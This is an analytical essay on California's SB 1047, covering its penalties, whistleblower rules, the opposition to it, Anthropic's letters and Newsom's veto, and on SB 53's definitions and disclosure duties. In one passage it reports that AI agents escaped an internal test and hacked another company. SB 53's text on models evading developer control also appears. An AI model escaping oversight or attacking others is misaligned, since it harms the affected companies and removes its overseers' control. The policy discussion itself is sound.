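The August amendments moved the condition from the injunction to the penalty. They also removed the express mention of shutdown and deletion, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had listed in July among the orders a court could make. Calvin explained that the new wording on injunctions followed existing California law more closely, and that courts there grant an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A judge could presumably still have ordered a shutdown if no milder order would have been enough, since the final text did not rule it out.

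Anthropic had proposed letting the state enforce, before any harm occurred, the duty to publish a protocol, but the final bill left the state with little more than an injunction for that. The bill went further than Anthropic's proposal in letting the attorney general seek an injunction over every duty, including those that depended on reasonable care. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this "a vector for overreach", though it agreed that the amendments had substantially narrowed enforcement before harm. It had a similar worry about the annual audits, because auditors working under binding state regulations would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which might reintroduce the state's view of good practice.

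The argument for penalties before harm is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer could pay. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $4 billion for society but only $50 million for the company, which cannot lose more than it has. A developer that cared only about its own money would therefore refuse to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. The commenter concluded that the law should penalize the risk itself, as it penalizes nuclear plants for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Another commenter preferred compulsory insurance.

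This seems right for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, and the final bill addressed it only partly, through the injunction and the penalty for imminent threats. The post described the power to sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan as the bill's main way to prevent a catastrophe. Some of that power survived in August, because the state could still have asked a judge to order better tests. But a developer that expected to lose such a case would have had little reason to improve its tests before the state sued. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, found it "rather scary" to hold back the serious fines until this late.

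### Punitive damages

The percentage ceilings were the same for a careless developer and a malicious one. A worse state of mind would have increased the amount owed through punitive damages, which SB 1047 allowed under section 3294 of the California Civil Code. A plaintiff can recover these only on top of actual damages, so somebody must have suffered a loss. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant was guilty of malice, oppression or fraud.

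Malice includes an intention to injure, which an AI developer is unlikely to have. It also includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, which is a more likely basis for punitive damages. Like recklessness, this requires the defendant to know of the danger, but the conduct must also be bad enough that ordinary people would despise it. Oppression means despicable conduct that inflicts cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of someone's rights. A developer would commit fraud if it hid a dangerous test result from a customer, intending to cause injury or to deprive the customer of property or legal rights.

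Punitive damages require "clear and convincing" proof, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025), a standard jury instruction. In most civil cases, a plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing proof is a higher standard, according to the California law firm Shouse Law Group. A jury that thought a developer had probably known about a danger, but was far from sure, could award ordinary damages for carelessness but not punitive damages.

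*California Jury Instruction CACI 3947 Punitive Damages* requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company to also show that an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, oppression or fraud, authorized or approved somebody else's misconduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. A managing agent is roughly someone senior enough to set corporate policy. Notes on punitive damages from Justia, a legal information site, cite a 2003 appeal decision that requires clear and convincing evidence on these points as well.

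Suppose an engineer discovers that a model's filter against questions about nerve agents hardly works, and hides the result to protect a bonus. The model goes on sale and people die. The engineer may well have acted with malice, but the company would not owe punitive damages unless someone in its leadership knew of the concealment or approved it afterwards. If the engineer instead reported the failure to the chief technology officer, who read the report and released the model anyway to beat a competitor, the case for punitive damages would look much stronger.

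It is often hard to prove what the leaders of a large company knew. SB 1047 would have made this easier, because the statement of compliance had to describe the materials that the signing officer had reviewed. An officer who listed the engineer's report would have found it hard to deny having seen it. The bill set no limit on punitive damages, so in a bad enough case they could have exceeded the percentage penalty.

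### Auditors and cloud companies

SB 1047 would have held auditors to a looser standard than developers. The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, and the state could also have penalized them for breaking the other audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard. But an auditor that missed an obvious hole in a developer's safeguards through sloppy work would have owed no penalty under the bill, even though the developer could have broken the law through ordinary carelessness.

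Companies that ran large computing clusters had separate duties, with no fault requirement. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have procedures to verify the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and shut down its computing if necessary.

The bill was apparently meant to cap penalties for auditors and cluster operators at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. A violation could be penalized even if it harmed no one. As drafted, though, the $50,000 cap referred only to the section on computing clusters, so on a literal reading an auditor's first violation had no cap except the $10 million total. The clause also cited the wrong paragraph for misrepresentation, the one that required developers to publish their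 audit reports. This error would probably have mattered little, because the wording on intentional violations would have covered an auditor who knowingly lied.

These were small sums in an industry where one training run costs more than $100 million. Mowshowitz worried that a company might decide the fine was worth paying. A $50,000 fine is at most 0.05 percent of what a cluster operator charges for that much computing power. An auditing firm might have cared more about its reputation than about the money.

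### Contracts and corporate structures

SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that sought to waive liability under the bill, obstruct its enforcement, or shift a developer's liability to its customers. For example, a developer could not have used its terms of service to make a hospital reimburse it for penalties arising from the hospital's use of the model. This was stricter than the ordinary rule for liability waivers such as those used by gyms. The ban on shifting liability applied to deals made in exchange for access to the developer's products, so it would not obviously have prevented a developer from buying insurance.

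A company could also have put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, leaving the state little to collect. The bill would have required courts to disregard such a structure and hold the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the full amount from any of them. This would have applied only if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" designed the structure to limit or avoid liability, and the structure would otherwise have frustrated recovery. A subsidiary set up for ordinary tax reasons would not have met the first condition, even if it later ran out of money.

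### Employees who reported a danger

To seek an early injunction, the attorney general would have needed to learn of problems before they caused an accident. Section 22607 therefore would have protected employees who took information to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. A developer could not stop them from doing so, for example with a confidentiality agreement, or punish them afterwards. Employees were protected, even if they turned out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the second case, the model did not have to be a covered model, and the employer did not have to be breaking any law.

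"Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in them. Employees needed only a good-faith belief to use this channel.

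Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, except that an employee whose rights the company violated could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, for instance to get a job back while the case continued. The attorney general could separately seek the Labor Code's penalty for retaliation, without having to show that the violation had endangered the public.

Anthropic considered the whistleblower protections too broad. In its July letter, it warned that spurious reports could leak trade secrets and that the rules for contractors might extend to food vendors. The August amendments let contractors' staff use the developer's internal channel, so each contractor did not need its own, but Anthropic still thought the protections could be abused. The risk of leaks seems modest, since the bill protected reports to two state offices but not to the press. Either office could publish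 a complaint if it judged that doing so served the public interest, but it had to remove confidential information first.

The same section banned false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only if they already violated another state law, such as the law on unfair competition. Anthropic had counted honesty about protocols among the bill's main benefits. The bill added less here than the company suggested, because the ban would not have covered a misleading statement that was otherwise lawful.

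## Why was SB 1047 opposed, and why did the governor veto it?

The dispute over SB 1047 was most heated after the bill passed the California Senate in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. In July its author, Scott Wiener, told Fortune (2024) that the split between AI safety experts and venture capitalists was like the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*. By September the opponents included OpenAI, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight Democratic members of Congress from California.

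The dates of the opponents' letters matter because lawmakers kept changing the bill, most importantly in August, when they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Some objections were fair when they were written but out of date by the time Newsom had to decide.

Supporters argued that the bill asked for very little. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation because it created no licensing regime. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI. Wiener (2024) noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to the U.S. Senate. The largest developers had also promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Wiener wanted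 to turn those promises into law. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he complained of a habit of waiting for technology to do harm "and then wringing our hands".

### Could anyone have met the standard?

In June the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a think tank, objected in a coalition letter that the bill's "limited duty exemption" would require developers to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional, and the bill did not require certainty even from developers that sought it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the claim about guarantees among four common misreadings of the bill. The objection had been more accurate in the spring, when the test for the exemption was stricter, and it no longer applied after an Assembly committee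 removed the exemption later in June.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the argument on 2 August. The firm pointed out that the bill defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not. It also objected to the certifications that officers would have signed under penalty of perjury. An officer might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster, so lawyers would advise startups to list every risk they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the certifications.

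Y Combinator, which funds startups, had gone further and promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse. This was wrong, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Brookings quotes Wiener as replying that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury". Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury required knowledge of the facts, but worried about how officers would behave under the threat of a perjury charge.

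The August amendments met most of these objections by adopting reasonable care, a standard with centuries of case law, and by removing the penalty of perjury. Brookings thought the new standard would probably reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty. The objection about padded lists still applied, because an officer had to assess the possible harms in a signed statement, and a cautious lawyer would have wanted a long list.

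Some opponents hardly changed their argument after the bill was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce conceded in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to lawmakers on 23 August, that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but said they missed most of the core concerns. On 6 September the Chamber (2024) wrote to Newsom for a coalition of business groups, complaining of liability "regardless of culpability". It asked him to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and held them automatically liable if somebody did.

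By September, this description fit the bill poorly, because the bill relied mainly on a standard of reasonable care. The Chamber was right only about minor provisions, such as the duty of developers to follow their own protocols, which a careful developer could still have broken. The Chamber also claimed that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

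The Chamber's best question was whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model without ruling out that someone would use it to make a weapon. Release could be reasonable under negligence law, which does not require zero risk. But when the harm is thousands of deaths, even a small chance may be too much, and a developer with a powerful model and imperfect safeguards would have had to guess whether releasing it was reasonable.

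Anthropic had answered the engine comparison in July, using a laptop as its example. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This argument is persuasive for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, where the refusals stay in place, but weaker for one that anyone can download and retrain.

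### Would the bill have ended open release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone run, study and alter the model. Meta did this with its Llama models. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that favor open software, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect the open-source community.

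Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies make them available (Lofgren, 2024). If the law held the original developers liable for other people's misuse, she argued, they would stop publishing their models.

Much of the anger was about the "kill switch", the opponents' name for the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would destroy open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. According to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024), she also said it would "further dampen the efforts" of university students and researchers who already had far less data and computing power than the big companies.

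Wiener replied to Lofgren that the bill clearly gave a developer no duty to shut down a model that had left its possession. That was the intention, but the text was less clear. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to modified and unmodified copies but not to "a covered model" itself. Brookings, which is otherwise critical of the opponents, agrees that this could have caused real confusion. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding the missing words.

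Lofgren also opposed the switch because, she wrote, no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could shut down. But businesses already build on models they reach over the internet, which the companies running them can withdraw at any time. The bill would have changed little for those businesses, and after August it clearly did not cover a copy that an entrepreneur had downloaded.

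Liability for altered copies was the more serious problem. According to Brookings, under the 16 May text a company could have altered another company's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. Lawmakers closed that gap with a limit on computing power in June and the $10 million threshold in August. The Chamber still objected, giving the example of a third party that fine-tunes a model on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer never used. If the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, the original developer could still have been liable for the result, but only if it had failed to take reasonable care and had materially enabled the harm.

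This part of the objection was sound, and no amendment resolved it. Brookings reports that a determined person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would have known this, and a court might well have found the release careless. The bill would therefore have discouraged open release of the most dangerous models. Whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous the models are, and ordinary negligence law might have discouraged their open release anyway.

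Lofgren cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the federal government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. The advice is weaker evidence against SB 1047 than it appears to be, because the bill's duties would have applied only to models more powerful than any that existed that summer. In a letter on the amended bill, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow House Democrat from California, added that a developer in another state could publish the same weights and Californians could download them (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Wiener answered that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. A developer with no business there could have ignored the bill, but it is hard to think of a large American AI company that does no business in California.

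### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

In August NetChoice (2024), a trade association, published a joint letter asking for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories, who said they came from across the ideological spectrum, accepted that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith. Andreessen Horowitz argued that American law has usually left companies free to research and develop technology, regulating it only when products reach the public. The firm added that making a biological weapon or launching a large cyberattack is already a crime, so the state should punish people who do these things.

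Amending SB 1047 to meet this objection would have made it a different bill, and Brookings treats the dispute as a genuine disagreement. The opponents' rule works well for most uses of AI. If a bank uses a model to unlawfully reject loan applicants, regulators can find the bank, and the bank has a strong reason to avoid a fine.

Punishing misuse works much less well for mass murder. Someone willing to release a pathogen may not fear prison, and punishment comes too late for the victims. The developer is easier to find, can test the model in advance, and has money to lose. A rule about use also does not make developers protect their model weights from theft, and it is unclear whom the rule would punish when a model causes harm by acting on its own.

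Lofgren and Eshoo offered a more practical alternative for weapons, federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. These controls would hinder attackers whichever model they used, including foreign models that California could never regulate. They would not stop cyberattacks, which need no laboratory, and a country could have both these controls and rules on AI models.

### Were the dangers hypothetical and the science too young?

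In her August letter, Lofgren argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, while misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes were already hurting people. She also thought the methods for testing models were too immature to support a law. Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, repeated the word "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom on 15 August, Mission Local reported two years later. The Washington Examiner quotes Meta as accusing the bill of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

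Wiener answered that the developers took the dangers seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create novel pathogens and said that "today we cannot defend against those things". As for present harms, the California legislature was still considering some 30 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes and election deception. Wiener said that a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 opposed some or all of those too.

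Lofgren was right that nobody could show in 2024 that an AI model had caused a catastrophe. But a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens. The useful evidence is about what models can do and how fast they are improving, and Anthropic wrote to Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. One of the risks, that capable models would act outside their developer's control, soon stopped being hypothetical. Mission Local reported that in the summer of 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, though the hack was nowhere near a mass-casualty event.

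The complaint that the science was immature was stronger against earlier versions of the bill. Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist. The spring version did, but since June the bill had only required developers to consider such guidance. Wiener added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published a detailed draft, and that legislators would never act if they waited for perfectly clear standards.

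After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the added flexibility but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, which the final bill did not do, but a weaker reason to reject a duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, a developer would only have had to do what a sensible developer would have done with the methods available. But because the science is new, court rulings would have been hard to predict, and developers would have faced that uncertainty for years.

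### Was this a matter for Washington?

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, two days after the Assembly had amended the bill, and based nearly all of its case on federal authority. It argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the experts to deal with them. It also argued that the country would be less safe if states competed for the same few experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, had made a similar case for federal action in May, so the amendments had little bearing on the argument.

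Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is mostly fair. OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but not to the duty of care, the audits or the size of the penalties.

The better reply was that Congress was not acting. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi, who worked for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising for members of a gridlocked Congress to try to obstruct a state that was acting. Lofgren and Eshoo reasonably answered that they had defended California's privacy laws against federal override, but thought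 this subject was different because the national interest was so large. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time. In 2026 Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce far beyond any local benefit. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide that question. The firm also complained that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with California. In the same letter, it warned that developers would leave the state to escape the bill. These last two objections cannot both be quite right, because a law that reached developers everywhere would give them no reason to move.

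### Would startups have suffered?

Opponents described the bill as a threat to small companies despite its $100 million threshold. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) warned on 6 August that the bill could stifle innovation, and Li wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models.

Andreessen Horowitz gave the most detailed version of this objection, writing that many young AI companies raise more than $100 million and that the bill covered fine-tuned models regardless of their cost. Wiener exaggerated when he said the bill did not apply to startups, because a startup that spent $100 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google. But a startup that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on computing power for a single model, and a company that can spend that much can also afford to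 test the model.

The firm read the text on fine-tuning correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Until August, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the threshold for an original model, so it would have cost about $30 million at prices that put 10^26 operations at $100 million. The firm said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. But none of the three was a fine-tuned version of someone else's covered model, so the 10^26 threshold applied to them instead. The firm also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. According to Brookings, this misread the definition of "developer", which included only those who used enough computing power to pass one of the thresholds.

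The August amendments addressed the remaining concern about small companies by adding the $10 million minimum, which protected them even if computing became much cheaper. Startups that rely on free models would still have been hurt indirectly if Meta had stopped publishing its models, so the best argument about startups depends on the argument about open weights.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was the only leading developer to offer the legislature a detailed list of changes. On 23 July it wrote that it did not support the bill but would do so if lawmakers accepted all of its amendments. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", meaning a published safety plan, honesty about that plan, and an incentive to make the plan work.

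The letter's main request was to limit enforcement before any harm occurred to a few clear cases, such as a missing protocol. It argued that the state and its new agency might be wrong about which precautions worked, and that the agency would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. If the law punished companies only for catastrophes, it argued, developers could use their own knowledge to prevent them. Developers who doubted a risk could ignore it, "though they do so at their own peril".

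The final bill gave Anthropic a good part of what it wanted:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Largely granted for penalties, which needed harm or imminent danger; injunctions remained available for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Granted, though some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
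| Drop the rules on uniform prices for models and computing | Granted |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Granted |
| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Granted in part, with a $10 million minimum |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
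| Remove the catch-all category of comparable grave harms | Refused |

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic did not go as far as endorsing the bill, but its letter was much more favourable than OpenAI's letter of the same day. It expected the burden to be feasible for companies like itself, and praised the bill for clarifying that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others.

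Brookings says that the concession on penalties significantly reduced the bill's protective power, but its account does not mention that injunctions were still available before any harm occurred.

In its August letter, Anthropic also made a good argument against relying on transparency alone. It warned that if a law only made companies publish their plans, they could announce very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted "harder incentives" as well, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, and criticized SB 1047 for "prescriptive technical mandates". The shutdown duty and the cloud rules might fit that description, but the safety protocol does not, because the bill left its details to each company, an approach Anthropic had praised in 2024.

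### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but his veto message agreed with Wiener on several points (Newsom 2024). He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that there must be clear and enforceable consequences "for bad actors". He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

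Newsom's main objection was that the bill used size as a proxy for danger by covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. The premise is reasonable, since a small model trained on the right biological data could conceivably be more useful to a terrorist than a huge chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. The state agency could not have fixed this later, because it had no power to lower the $100 million threshold.

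Newsom's objection that the bill covered too few dangerous models is an odd reason for a veto. The natural remedy is to cover more of them, and leaving the large ones unregulated makes nobody safer. Lawmakers had also chosen the cost threshold to spare small companies, so a bill that met his objection would have angered the investors who were already complaining about startups. Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would create a false sense of security, which is a risk with any law that solves part of a problem. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies earning more than $500 million a year.

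Newsom also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This is a milder form of the argument for regulating uses of AI. It makes sense for a model that screens job applicants or controls a power station, but it fits the harms in SB 1047 poorly. Somebody trying to make a nerve agent might use an ordinary chat window, with no sensitive data or critical decisions involved. The same model writes wedding speeches for other customers, and its developer cannot know at release which of them it will serve.

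The remark about basic functions is also misleading, because SB 1047's duties would have applied to the large model itself, whatever it was later used for. The bill would not have required new tests each time a customer used the model to summarize an email.

Newsom also wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. He faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a phrase he did not explain. Presumably he meant a study of how quickly models were gaining dangerous abilities. The criticism had some merit, since the legislature had picked round numbers for its thresholds. But the bill was fairly adaptable, with adjustable computing thresholds, annual reviews and a standard of care that would have risen with the industry's knowledge.

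Newsom's veto message never mentions the duty of reasonable care, and it does not discuss the ban on release, the attorney general's powers, the percentage penalties, liability for altered copies or open-source models. The closest phrase is "stringent standards", but there he was objecting to which systems the standards would cover. He may have disliked negligence as the test for AI developers, but he gave other reasons for the veto, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a rejection of that test.

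### The lobbying

The campaign against the bill was large, but the public record doesn't show how much it influenced Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator attacked the bill so fiercely that Wiener published a letter in July accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", Fortune reported. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters, and that the companies said little about the whistleblower protections. Lofgren supported those protections.

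Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it rare for federal lawmakers to press a governor over a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". After the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats, and repeated that regulation should rest on "empirical data".

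Newsom's veto message repeated some of the opponents' arguments. The Chamber had told him three weeks earlier that the bill equated size with risk and would leave cheaper dangerous models unchecked. It had also suggested an executive order or a new bill the following year, which is roughly what happened. Mission Local's account of the congressional letter says that "Newsom listened".

That may be true, but similar arguments do not prove influence. Newsom seems to have had doubts before the last round of letters arrived, because earlier in 2024 he had warned an audience at Berkeley against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". The Chamber quoted those words back to him. He also rejected the argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, which OpenAI and the members of Congress had pressed hardest. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field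 to help the state with its next attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

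## What counts as a violation of SB 53?

After the veto, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". They argued that companies know most about their own models, so the state should draw on their expertise, but it should also make them disclose what they know and have outsiders check it.

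The report proposed public disclosure, third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. It endorsed no particular bill, and none of its eight principles was a duty of care. It answered the complaint that the dangers were hypothetical by counting simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that had already happened.

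Senator Scott Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In July he expanded it to follow the report. The new version would write into law the safety commitments that leading developers had made voluntarily, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The resulting law lets the state penalize a company for breaking its own published safety plan, but lets the company decide how much the plan promises.

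### Who has to comply

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Operations used for the developer's later fine-tuning count toward the total. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year. San Francisco Public Press' article on the signing, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, named five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

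Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that concealed a fatal accident would break the law without owing SB 53's penalty. The state might still try suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 preserves the remedies in other laws.

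The revenue threshold was controversial. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted this warning in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Their objection has some merit, because a startup can raise and spend billions of dollars on training before it earns $500 million in a year. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after, but only the legislature can change them.

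### Which disasters the law covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. It must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

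- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone can get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's bioweapon instructions because a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

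The condition about human oversight excludes much cybercrime. If a gang uses a model to write malware, checks its work at every step, and destroys $2 billion of hospital equipment, the model has acted with meaningful human oversight, so this is not the kind of cyberattack the law covers. The July draft covered it because that draft included models that merely assisted in an attack. The draft also counted losses from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law might not cover a model that steals $1 million from each of 1,500 companies over a year.

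The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition vague and overreaching in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. The group objected, with some justification, that the law gives no technical test for when a model has evaded control. It was less reliable on other points, since it also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

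SB 53 uses "foreseeable", a familiar word from negligence law, to help determine which risks a developer must write about and manage under its own plan. The word does not make the developer liable for failing to prevent a foreseeable disaster.

### What a developer has to publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

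- following national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- setting and testing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying mitigations;
- reviewing test results and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
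- making sure that staff carry out these processes;
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law requires a company to describe its approach to each of these but does not set a minimum for any of them. Singer, a lead writer of the working group's report, and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the law does not specify standards or methods, but requires a company to follow the ones in its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

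Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A company that already publishes this information in a "system card", the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, does not need a separate report.

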